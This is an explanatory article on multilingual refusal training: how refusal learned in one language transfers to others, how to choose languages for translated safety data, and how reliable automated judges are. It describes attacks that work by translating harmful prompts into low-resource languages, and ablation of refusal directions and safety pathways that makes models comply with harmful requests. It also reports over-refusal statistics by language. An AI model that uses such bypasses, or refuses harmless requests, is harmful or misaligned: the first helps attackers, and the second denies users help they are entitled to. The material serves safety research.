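# Choosing languages for translated refusal data, and how far refusal transfers between languages

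## Refusal training, translated data and the gap between languages

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers do most of this training in English, and the same model will often answer a request in Amharic or Burmese that it declines in English. An obvious remedy is to translate the English training examples into more languages, but translation and checking cost money, and no developer can pay for every language its users write in. Languages without their own examples depend on whatever protection carries over from the languages that have them.

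### What a refusal example is

Refusal data consists of training examples that pair a harmful prompt with an answer that declines it. The answer is usually a few sentences long and gives a reason for declining and perhaps a lawful alternative. Some collections also include a harmful answer to the same prompt, to show what the model should avoid.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only the prompt and the refusal. It adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more probable, by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th word or word fragment of the refusal, and the sum runs over the whole refusal.

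Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also needs the harmful answer. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model being trained gives the answer and the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Training minimises −log σ(β[r(refusal) − r(harmful answer)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer.

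Neither formula contains a term for any language except that of the example. If a model that learned to refuse in English also refuses in Polish, that is a by-product of how it handles the two languages.

Most refusal data starts out in English because the attack collections that researchers share, such as AdvBench, are in English. Research on language-model safety also still centres on English, according to a 2025 survey cited in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusal in Somali. General training text is weighted towards English too. OpenAI describes the data behind GPT-6 Astra as multilingual "with strong English coverage", though this refers to the whole corpus, not the refusal data specifically.

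### Translating an attack set

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version of the method. They create translated attack data by translating verified harmful English queries and their correct answers into each additional language, then train on the English and translated pairs together.

Researchers build test sets in much the same way. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse, an existing set of harmful and harmless prompts, to 23 languages. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and scoring how closely each matched the original in meaning, with 100 as a perfect match. Harmful prompts scored about 96 for Italian and about 88 for Khmer. The score can detect lost meaning, but the authors acknowledge that it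 cannot show whether a Khmer speaker would phrase the request that way or see the same harm in it.

Native speakers catch more problems in translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in which native speakers validated over 6,000 translated prompts. The machine translation into Cantonese was mixed with Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Evaluators also found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's work was not a harmful request under Canadian law, because the copyright has expired there, so a model trained to refuse it would be refusing a lawful request.

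### Languages as sources and targets

A source language is one in which developers supply refusal data, and a target language is one in which they want protection and test for it, whether or not they trained on it. If a team trains on Spanish refusals and tests in Portuguese, Spanish is the source and Portuguese is the target. The transfer is the change in Portuguese refusals that the Spanish training causes. Portuguese is also a held-out language if the team kept it out of the safety training to measure this transfer. A transfer matrix shows many such pairings, with a row for each source and a column for each target.

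Languages belong to the same family when they descend from a common ancestor, as Russian and Polish do within the Slavic family. A script is a writing system, and it doesn't always match the language's family. Russian uses Cyrillic, while Polish uses the Latin alphabet, as does Swahili, which belongs to another family.

A language's resource level is how much text exists to train models on. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so Aziz and colleagues go by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource above 1% (German, for example), medium-resource from 0.1% to 1% (Hindi) and low-resource below 0.1% (Yoruba). Miao and colleagues instead treat only English as high-resource and group Chinese and Italian with Swahili and Nepali, so their results for "non-high-resource" languages may concern languages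 with a lot of text.

### The size of the gap

According to *SomaliBench Eval*, Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages could bypass GPT-4's safeguards. The weakness persists in newer models. Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as a refusal or not. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

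| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Weakest low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | Amharic, 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | Amharic, 9.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | Burmese, 54.9% |

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of language. Gemma refused slightly more often in low-resource languages than Llama did in medium-resource ones, and refusal rates in Swahili ranged from 22.9% for Qwen to 86.2% for Gemma. Aziz and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall in refusals to models that detect the harm in a prompt but still do not refuse.

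These figures should be read alongside refusals of harmless prompts, which averaged about 10% in the low-resource languages. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless prompts and 43.5% of harmful ones, so its refusals there had little to do with harm. Results for harmful prompts alone would have made Yoruba look like Qwen's best-protected low-resource language.

These three models are small and date from 2024. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala. It has only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer changes a rate by about seven points. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help to fulfil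 it. The model decided whether to fetch the page and then answered. Four commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fetched the page for 39.1% of the requests in English and 70.9% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Once they had the page, 46.5% of their answers were harmful in English and 60.7% in the other four languages.

Poor translation might explain a result like that. Nawal and colleagues tested this by keeping only the Igbo requests that independent judges had accepted as faithful translations. Across all ten models in the study, page-fetching still rose by 23.3 points from English to Igbo, compared with 27.5 points before the filtering.

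Vij and colleagues report a smaller gap in the government institutes' exercise, where two open models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results in every language, including Swahili and Telugu. The institutes scored whether an answer was acceptable rather than whether it was a refusal, and they included some innocent prompts among the harmful ones, so their figures do not measure quite the same thing as those of Aziz and colleagues.

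Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives newer figures for a frontier model. The model avoided giving harmful help on 94.67% of harmful prompts without a system prompt, and on 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app. The prompts were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. Anthropic also pools the seven languages into one rate. If each language supplied an equal share of the prompts, one that lagged 20 points behind the other six would lower the pooled rate by less than three points. High scores of this sort are encouraging for speakers of Russian or Hindi, but they are very little evidence of how the model behaves in Yoruba.

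### What the scores count

Many studies report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. On AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench, Miao and colleagues measured an ASR for Llama-3.1-8B of 1.5% in English and 48.6% in Swahili. SFT reduced the Swahili ASR to 17.3% and DPO to 18.2%. But success on one test set is weak evidence that a model is safe in a language. On MultiJail, a different set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers, the same training barely changed the Swahili ASR, which was 37.8% before training, 39.4% after SFT and 37.1% after DPO.

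ASR and refusal rate do not add up to 100%, because a garbled or irrelevant answer is useless to an attacker but is not a refusal. Aziz and colleagues instructed their judge not to count such answers as refusals, so Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic does not mean that 95.6% of attacks succeeded. Garbled answers are common. Nawal and colleagues audited non-harmful answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and found that 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either cited language difficulties or were unusable. A model can therefore look safer in a language only because it handles that language poorly, and it may lose that safety as its command of the language improves.

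Developers have to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Over-refusal can vary by language. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering, found that GPT-4o declined no questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Safety training sometimes increases over-refusal. After Miao and colleagues applied their training method to Qwen3-8B, its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. The rate fell slightly for the other two models they trained.

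### How far to trust automated judges

Almost all of these figures come from one model grading another. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of the judge model's labels, 100 in each of six low-resource languages. The people agreed with the judge on 92.5% of the labels, ranging from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labelled an answer a refusal and the people had not. Overall, the judge counted 146 refusals and the people counted 127. This error is too small to explain the 44-point fall between tiers, and correcting it would lower the low-resource refusal rate further.

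Miao and colleagues report less reassuring results. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier (a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe). The two models agreed on 97% of answers in English, 79% in Hungarian and 65% in Swahili. A separate human check of 1,000 samples across ten languages showed average agreement of more than 86%. But when the two models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates in Swahili add up to at least 35%.

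Swahili thus has the best agreement in one study and the worst in the other, most likely because the judges answered different questions. Refusals tend to follow a formula, so a judge can spot one without following the rest of the answer closely, but a judge has to understand an answer to decide whether it is harmful.

The problem also affects larger languages. In the government institutes' test, the judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers, compared with 15.0% in Telugu. Aziz and colleagues' judge rated Llama as refusing only 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, but both rates rose above 95% when they used PolyGuard, another safety classifier, instead. A third classifier, Qwen3Guard, changed the original rates by only seven or eight points. The annotators in the institutes' test noticed that models avoid a blunt "no" in Japanese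 and Korean, where it would be impolite, and some judges may be missing these indirect refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) found the same problem in ten African languages, where measured refusal rates rose when a purpose-built evaluator replaced the baseline one.

When languages score only a few points apart, their ranking may therefore reflect the judge more than the model. Comparing one language before and after training, with the same judge, is safer, and it is the comparison a developer needs to tell whether refusal data helped. The languages with the widest gap are also among the hardest to translate into and to grade. A developer with money for only five or ten languages could choose these, or larger languages whose refusals might carry over to several others.

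## Users, attackers and costs in the choice of languages

Choosing languages on a limited budget is an optimisation problem. The developer picks a set of source languages S, and a number of examples nₛ for each language s in S, so as to

minimise Σₜ wₜ (ASRₜ + λ · ORₜ)

subject to Σₛ (fₛ + nₛ · cₛ) ≤ B.

The first sum runs over the target languages. For each language t, ASRₜ is the attack success rate after training and ORₜ is the over-refusal rate. The weight wₜ is how much language t matters to the developer, and the weights add up to 1. The constant λ sets how much a point of over-refusal counts relative to a point of attack success. If λ is 0.5, training that cuts ASR by 4 points and adds 10 points of over-refusal makes the total one point worse.

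The second sum is the cost of the languages in S. Adding a language costs fₛ regardless of how much data the developer buys in it, and each example costs another cₛ. The total cannot exceed the budget B.

A target language doesn't have to be in S. Because refusal transfers between languages, ASRₜ and ORₜ depend on everything the developer buys, and the developer has to take measurements to find the best purchase. The weights depend on whom the developer wants to protect, so measurement alone can't determine them.

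### The typical user and the attacker

The obvious weight for a language is its share of users, which makes the sum describe the typical user's experience but gives almost no weight to small languages. Suppose 20% of users write in one language, where the ASR is 5%, and 0.1% write in another, where it is 50%. Cutting the first rate by one point lowers the weighted sum by 0.2 points. Eliminating every harmful answer in the second language lowers it by only 0.05 points, so a developer who weights by users would leave the second language alone.

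An attacker would choose the language with the largest ASRₜ, and wouldn't need to speak it, since a translation program can convert both the prompt and the answer. To guard against attackers, a developer would minimise the largest ASRₜ instead of the weighted sum, and spend first on whichever language is weakest.

The right objective depends on the harm. A single answer about a weapon may be all an attacker needs, so the risk depends on the weakest language. Advice that encourages self-harm mostly endangers the person who asked for it, who is probably writing in their everyday language, so each language's share of users is a better guide. Over-refusal only hurts people with honest requests, so there is reason to weight it by users under either objective. A developer can also combine the two objectives by minimising the user-weighted sum while keeping every language below a maximum ASR.

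Even a low rate of harmful answers adds up when an attacker tries several languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2.5% of harmful prompts in each of 12 languages. If the outcomes in different languages were independent, an attacker who tried a prompt in all 12 would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.975¹²) of getting at least one harmful answer.

In practice, failures are correlated across languages, because one model is answering 12 versions of the same request. A request that gets through in Thai is more likely than average to get through in Korean. If the same 2.5% of prompts succeed in every language, the attacker gains nothing by switching. If no prompt succeeds in more than one language, the chance that a prompt succeeds in at least one of the 12 rises to 30%.

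A case in between is more realistic. Suppose a tenth of prompts are borderline and succeed a quarter of the time in any given language, while the rest never succeed. The ASR is still 2.5% in each language, but the chance that a prompt succeeds in at least one language is just under 10%, or 97% for the borderline prompts alone. A developer who has already tested the same prompts in every language can measure this chance directly by counting how many succeed in at least one.

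Averages across languages are even less informative because they can hide the one language an attacker needs. Eleven languages at zero and one at 30% also average 2.5%.

### Which languages people use

Weighting languages by their users requires usage data, and the available sources disagree. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers adults on the company's individual plans and assigns each person to the language of most of their messages. By that count, over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

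English looks far more dominant in other collections. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared through public links. *State of AI* (2026) counts the tokens, or word fragments, that models process through OpenRouter, a service used mostly by developers to access many models. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) uses a sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website for trying out and comparing models. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs.

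| Source | Unit counted | English | Largest other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Shared conversations | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, all others under 3% |
| *State of AI* | Tokens | 82.9% | Simplified Chinese 5.0%, Russian 2.5%, Spanish 1.4%, Thai 1.0% |
| *Whose Facts Count?* | Conversations | 76.3% | Chinese 1.8%, Spanish 1.7%, German 1.3% |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | Conversations | 60.7% | Persian 11.3%, Chinese 5.7%, Russian 4.8% |

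In all of the sources, use is concentrated in a few languages. English and Japanese together make up 80% of the shared conversations, and five languages account for 93% of OpenRouter's tokens. But developers already have refusal data in English, so their choice depends on the order of the remaining languages, which differs greatly between sources. If developers weighted languages by the shared conversations, Japanese would get nearly half of the weight outside English. They would start with Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic if they used weights from ChatGPT's users instead.

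Much of this is due to how researchers collected the data. OpenRouter's customers write a lot of code, often with English instructions. Token counts are also higher for languages that models split into many fragments, which may be partly why Thai is in the top five. The 600 sampled conversations include only one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, although *Whose Facts Count?* cites estimates that these languages account for 5.2%, 4.8% and 4.3% of internet users. Yoruba makes up 3.1% of the Australian conversations, more likely because of a few heavy users or language detection errors than because it is widely spoken in Australia. A developer whose product is already on the market would do better to count its own users by language.

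Many people also use more than one language. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found in a survey that 95% of Italian chatbot users wrote in Italian and 52% also used English, often using English for work and Italian for personal matters. If the same holds elsewhere, a count of all messages will underweight the languages in which people ask about their health or relationships.

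Weights based on today's users also go out of date. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), South Korea, Thailand and Japan showed the largest movement in AI adoption, and Microsoft credits part of Asia's growth to better performance in Asian languages. Poor performance seems to have the opposite effect. According to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, the share of people who use AI in such countries is about 20% lower than expected from their economies and populations. User counts therefore leave out some of the people a developer might protect, because models work badly in their languages.

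Languages with a small presence on the web can still have many users. OpenAI found that, among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown most in relative share since July 2023. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B refused fewer harmful prompts in Burmese than in any other language tested.

### What one more language costs

Machine translation is now the cheap part of producing this data, at least for large languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to translate sensitive-looking but harmless prompts, and native speakers rated 50 of the translations in Korean and 50 in Chinese. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Korean translations averaged 4.76 for faithfulness to the English and 4.38 for naturalness, and the Chinese translations averaged 4.78 and 4.32. No translation got the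 lowest rating, but with only 50 rated in each language, up to about 6% of all the translations could be that bad without one appearing in the sample.

On an automatic quality score, Korean ranked highest of six languages, at 0.83, and Chinese lowest, at 0.77, with French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Thai in between. Native speakers found the Korean and the Chinese equally good, so small differences in such scores are a poor basis for deciding where to spend on review.

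In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) translated safety prompts into 100 languages, and the low-resource languages took more work. For high-resource languages, they could pick the best output of three general systems. These systems were too inaccurate for low-resource languages, so Bansal and Mishra used a specialised model for Indian languages and GPT-4.1 for the others, and checked some of the results against Google Translate.

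Newer models have probably narrowed this difference. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's test scores as a percentage of its own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi and 99.2% in both Bengali and Swahili, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 95.4% in Bengali. These scores do not measure translation, but a model that performs almost as well in Swahili as in English should understand most of the text it translates.

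On this evidence, machine translation with a spot check by native speakers is good enough for Chinese and Korean, and very likely for French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Thai. Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are reasonable candidates if the developer checks a larger sample. There is no comparable evidence for languages such as Igala. A large number of speakers doesn't guarantee good machine translation, since the Cantonese translations in the government institutes' exercise needed heavy editing.

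Review by native speakers can cost much more than the translation. If a reviewer needs two minutes per example, checking 5,000 examples takes about 167 hours, while a sample of 200 takes less than seven hours. In the formula, a full check raises the unit cost cₛ, while a fixed-size sample adds only to the fixed cost fₛ. Reviewers of refusal data also have to read unpleasant text. Yoon and colleagues warned their annotators about this and set up procedures to protect their wellbeing. They relied on volunteers, and had native speakers to check the judge's verdicts in English, Korean and Chinese, but not in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

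The developer also needs a judge that works in the new language; otherwise ASRₜ and ORₜ are unreliable. For large languages, an existing model may be good enough. Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agreed with native speakers on which of two answers was more helpful for about 77% of pairs in each of the three languages. Most disagreements were over whether to call a tie. They also had answers in Chinese, Korean and Thai machine-translated into English and judged again, and the overall result changed by less than one point. Where translation is reliable, a developer can therefore reuse an English judge at little cost.

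Some weakly protected languages are also hard to translate and grade, so the developer has to pay people to label answers before it can tell whether the training worked. This raises the fixed cost fₛ, which the developer may have to pay anyway under the worst-case objective. Under the user-weighted objective, a high fₛ combined with a small weight wₜ is usually enough to exclude a language, unless its data also protects languages with more users.

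### The uneven price of safety training

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and Yoon and colleagues measured whether speakers of some languages lose more than others. They compared each of four open models with a modified copy that had largely stopped refusing. The languages were English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

They measure safety gain on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts per language. The gain is the share of these prompts that get an unsafe answer from the copy, minus the share that get one from the original model. They measure safety cost on 300 harmless prompts per language that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The cost is the rate at which the judge finds the copy's answer more helpful than the original's, so 50% means the two are equally helpful.

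The table shows each language's difference from English in percentage points, with safety gain first and safety cost second. A language is worse than English on both measures when its gain is lower and its cost is higher.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B | Models where it loses on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | −3.8 / +1.8 | −1.3 / +11.6 | −1.6 / +20.1 | −2.5 / −10.4 | 3 |
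| Arabic | −4.1 / +4.6 | +0.6 / +12.9 | −2.2 / +19.3 | −1.9 / −13.3 | 2 |
| Korean | −5.7 / +3.8 | +1.9 / +12.2 | −1.9 / +20.1 | −7.0 / −13.6 | 2 |
| Chinese | −1.0 / −6.0 | +0.6 / +5.6 | −1.0 / +16.1 | +0.3 / −1.8 | 1 |
| Thai | +2.5 / −1.2 | −2.5 / +12.5 | +0.6 / +21.1 | −1.6 / −12.4 | 1 |

Yoon and colleagues write that most non-English languages suffer this "double penalty", but the table shows it in 9 of 20 cases, several of them marginal. Gemma's safety gain falls short by three to seven prompts out of 315. Llama's falls short more clearly in Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, but the extra cost in those languages is less than five points.

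The larger gaps from English in Gemma and Qwen2.5 are better established. The judge might have preferred longer answers, but the gaps remained among pairs of similar length, shrinking on average from 19.3 to 13.3 points in Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 in Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that did not look dangerous, the gap fell to 6.2 points in Gemma and disappeared in Qwen2.5, so most of the difference comes from prompts that might set off a refusal.

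The original Gemma still gave more helpful answers than its modified copy in both English and Vietnamese, though its lead was smaller in Vietnamese. The judge preferred the copy at a rate of 17.5% in English and 37.6% in Vietnamese. A larger drawback than in English therefore doesn't mean that safety training made the model worse overall. The modification also slightly damaged the copy, which scored 62.2 on a set of general tests against 66.0 for the original, so the comparison understates the drawbacks of safety training.

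Over-refusal is one of the drawbacks, and its rate varies by language. On the hardest set of harmless prompts, Gemma refused 22% in English, 33% in Korean, 37% in Chinese, 41% in Thai, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese. In an additional test, Llama refused 33% of the same prompts in French, compared with 10% in English and 7% in Thai, so the rate doesn't simply depend on the amount of text in a language. Each rate is based on only 100 prompts, but the 23-point gap between French and English is too large to be noise, so a developer can't use the English figure as ORₜ for French.

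On the two easier sets, refusal rates barely differed between the original models and their copies, but the gap in safety cost between languages remained. When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred one because it was more practical or covered more. Over-refusal rates don't measure this loss, so a developer who cares about it could replace ORₜ with a measure like safety cost.

Qwen3 is the exception, losing less helpfulness outside English. Yoon and colleagues think its safety training has less effect in other languages. To check, they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on 60,000 multilingual examples. One version also got 20,000 ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the version without safety data at a rate of 57.9% in English, but 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. For this model, English safety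 data made answers to harmless prompts less helpful mainly in English.

### How builders choose now

Published safety classifiers cover few of the world's languages. Bansal and Mishra count 8 for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard and 29 for DuoGuard. Their own classifier, CREST, covers 100 after training on 13 that they picked from groups of similar languages. PolyGuard's training data combines real conversations with human-verified machine translations, so each added language needed reviewers. Developers often use these classifiers as judges, so a language they don't cover is more expensive to add, and problems in it are harder to diagnose.

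Official support for a language may affect how much safety a model gains in it. Thai is the only one of the five non-English languages studied by Yoon and colleagues that Llama-3.3 officially supports, and the only one in which that model had a higher safety gain than in English. The researchers take this as a sign that targeted work helps, though one language in one model is weak evidence.

Laboratories test safety in a similarly short list of languages. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested harmful requests in seven languages and found minimal differences between them, with over-refusal at 0.06%. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again reports testing harmful requests in seven languages and acknowledges that output quality varies by language.

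Those seven languages use six scripts, which suggests a preference for variety over user numbers. They leave out Japanese, as well as Spanish and Portuguese, two of the three leading non-English languages on ChatGPT. French is related to Spanish and Portuguese and may be a fair substitute for them, but only if refusal transfers well between related languages.

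## How a refusal learned in one language reaches another

Training on French refusals changes a model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to read Spanish. Whether the change helps in Spanish depends on how much of the computation behind a refusal the two languages share. Researchers can measure this in open models, whose internal numbers they can read and alter. They find that large languages share a lot of this computation, but they disagree about small ones.

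### From prompt to refusal

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or word fragments) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and each layer updates them based on the surrounding text. After the final layer, the last token's vector summarises the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute the first word of its answer, which in a refusal is often a word such as "Sorry". The last token's vector at a given layer is the model's internal state at that layer.

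A Korean prompt and its Spanish translation have almost no tokens in common, so their vectors start far apart. They come closer in the middle layers. According to *LASA*, a 2026 paper on safety training, internal states in those layers are arranged mainly by meaning and much less by language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar pattern in the features that predict whether an answer will be harmful. Languages shared almost none of these features in the early layers and many more in the middle ones.

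Refusal training in Korean adjusts the weights so that internal states like those produced by the training prompts lead to a refusal. If the Spanish version of a prompt produces a similar state, the model becomes more likely to refuse it too, but the training has little effect if the state is different.

Some training methods are designed to increase this overlap. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that makes the vectors of a prompt and its translations point the same way. *LASA* applies safety training directly to the middle layers, and it cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.7% to 2.8%.

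### The harmfulness direction

Much of the evidence concerns a single quantity, the harmfulness direction. To find it, researchers feed a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average the internal states of each set at a chosen layer. If μ_H is the harmful average and μ_N the harmless one, the direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A prompt with internal state h then has the harmfulness score s = h · v, which says how far the state lies along the direction. Some papers call v the refusal direction, because shifting states along it changes whether the model refuses.

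Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that harmless English prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). The average harmless prompt scores 1.4 and the average harmful prompt 6.4. A model that refuses prompts scoring above the midpoint of 3.9 will refuse a typical harmful English prompt and answer a typical harmless one.

Now suppose that the averages in another language are (0, 1) for harmless prompts and (2, 3) for harmful ones. The difference is (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the English direction, on a scale where 1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. But the average harmless prompt scores 0.6 on the English direction, and the average harmful one only 3.4. A typical harmful prompt therefore falls below the 3.9 threshold and the model answers it, even though the two directions are nearly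 parallel.

### How parallel the directions are

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed the refusal direction in 14 languages, using up to 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each. The directions were approximately parallel. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers altered the models' internal states while the models answered, either removing the part along a direction or adding more of it.

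Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with far more harmful prompts in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages that had been well protected. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The effect was smaller in Yoruba, where adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts from 58% to 28%.

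German, Chinese and Thai belong to different families and use different scripts, so languages don't need to be related to share this mechanism. But Wang and colleagues tested finished models that already refused in most of these languages. Earlier multilingual safety training may have made the directions parallel, so the result doesn't show that adding refusals in one language would protect the model in another. Before computing each direction, they also dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. In a weakly protected language, the remaining prompts are the ones the model is most likely to handle as it does in English.

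Results differ in smaller languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three general-purpose models, using translations that native speakers had corrected. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts, r_en, reappears in the other language's difference, r_t, as (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en). In the toy example this is 14/25, or 56%. In the real models it was under 10% in 11 of 12 cases, and below zero in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts rewritten to suit the local culture gave similarly low figures, so unfamiliar phrasing in the literal translations was not the main cause of the low figures.

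These figures come from one layer, while Wang and colleagues picked the layer where the direction had the most effect, so other layers may still carry some signal. However, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, used Wang and colleagues' method and found a refusal direction parallel to the English one in Belarusian but not in Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba.

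A direction measured in English can also work in another language whose own direction is not very similar. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a related direction in Qwen3-32B, the one that separates the model's normal manner as an assistant from role-play. The cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and generally rose with the language's share of the web. Two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.97, so measurement noise explains little of the range. But when the researchers pushed the model away from its assistant manner in nine languages, using each language's own direction produced only 2.1 points more harmful answers than using the English one.

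### Shared neurons and pathways

Other researchers look for the individual parts of a model that produce refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons (here, single rows or columns of certain weight matrices) that matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They searched separately in each language, then kept the neurons it shared with English. These shared safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

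Switching off the safety neurons that other languages share with English raised the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench-x in those languages from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B, and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed it by less than half a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other languages rely on an English backbone, but their figures suggest that the shared neurons play a smaller role. When they switched off all of each language's safety neurons, shared or not, the average ASR rose by 26 points in Qwen3 and 37 in Llama. Those averages include English, so the comparison is rough, but a good deal of refusal seems to depend on neurons that a language doesn't share with English.

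Miao and colleagues extended the search to pathways, which are chains of safety neurons in successive layers that activate together or influence one another. Switching off the pathways shared with English raised the attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3. Switching off every safety pathway in Qwen3, including the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%. The size of such an effect is therefore a poor guide to how much of refusal two languages share.

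Miao and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen3 on refusals in English and other languages, but updated only the English safety pathways, about 0.6% of the model's parameters. The attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. When they used the same data to update an equal number of randomly chosen pathways, it fell only to 26.9%. Something about the English safety pathways makes updating them an effective way to teach refusal in several languages at once.

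*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compared the safety neurons for each pair of languages and found high overlap between high-resource languages. Low-resource languages overlapped less, both with high-resource languages and with one another. If refusals transfer through these shared neurons, training on refusals in one low-resource language may do little for another. Models also tend to be safer in languages with more overlap, but having more training text could explain both.

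### Why low-resource prompts escape

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when a model answers a harmful prompt in Amharic that it would refuse in English. Wang and colleagues think the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups are more distinct. In Llama, English prompts scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese prompts scored between 0.22 and 0.24.

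Yoruba fits this explanation badly. Its silhouette score was 0.32, higher than German's, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Yoruba prompts forming compact groups that still lie close together. If they are right, the silhouette score is not a reliable sign of danger.

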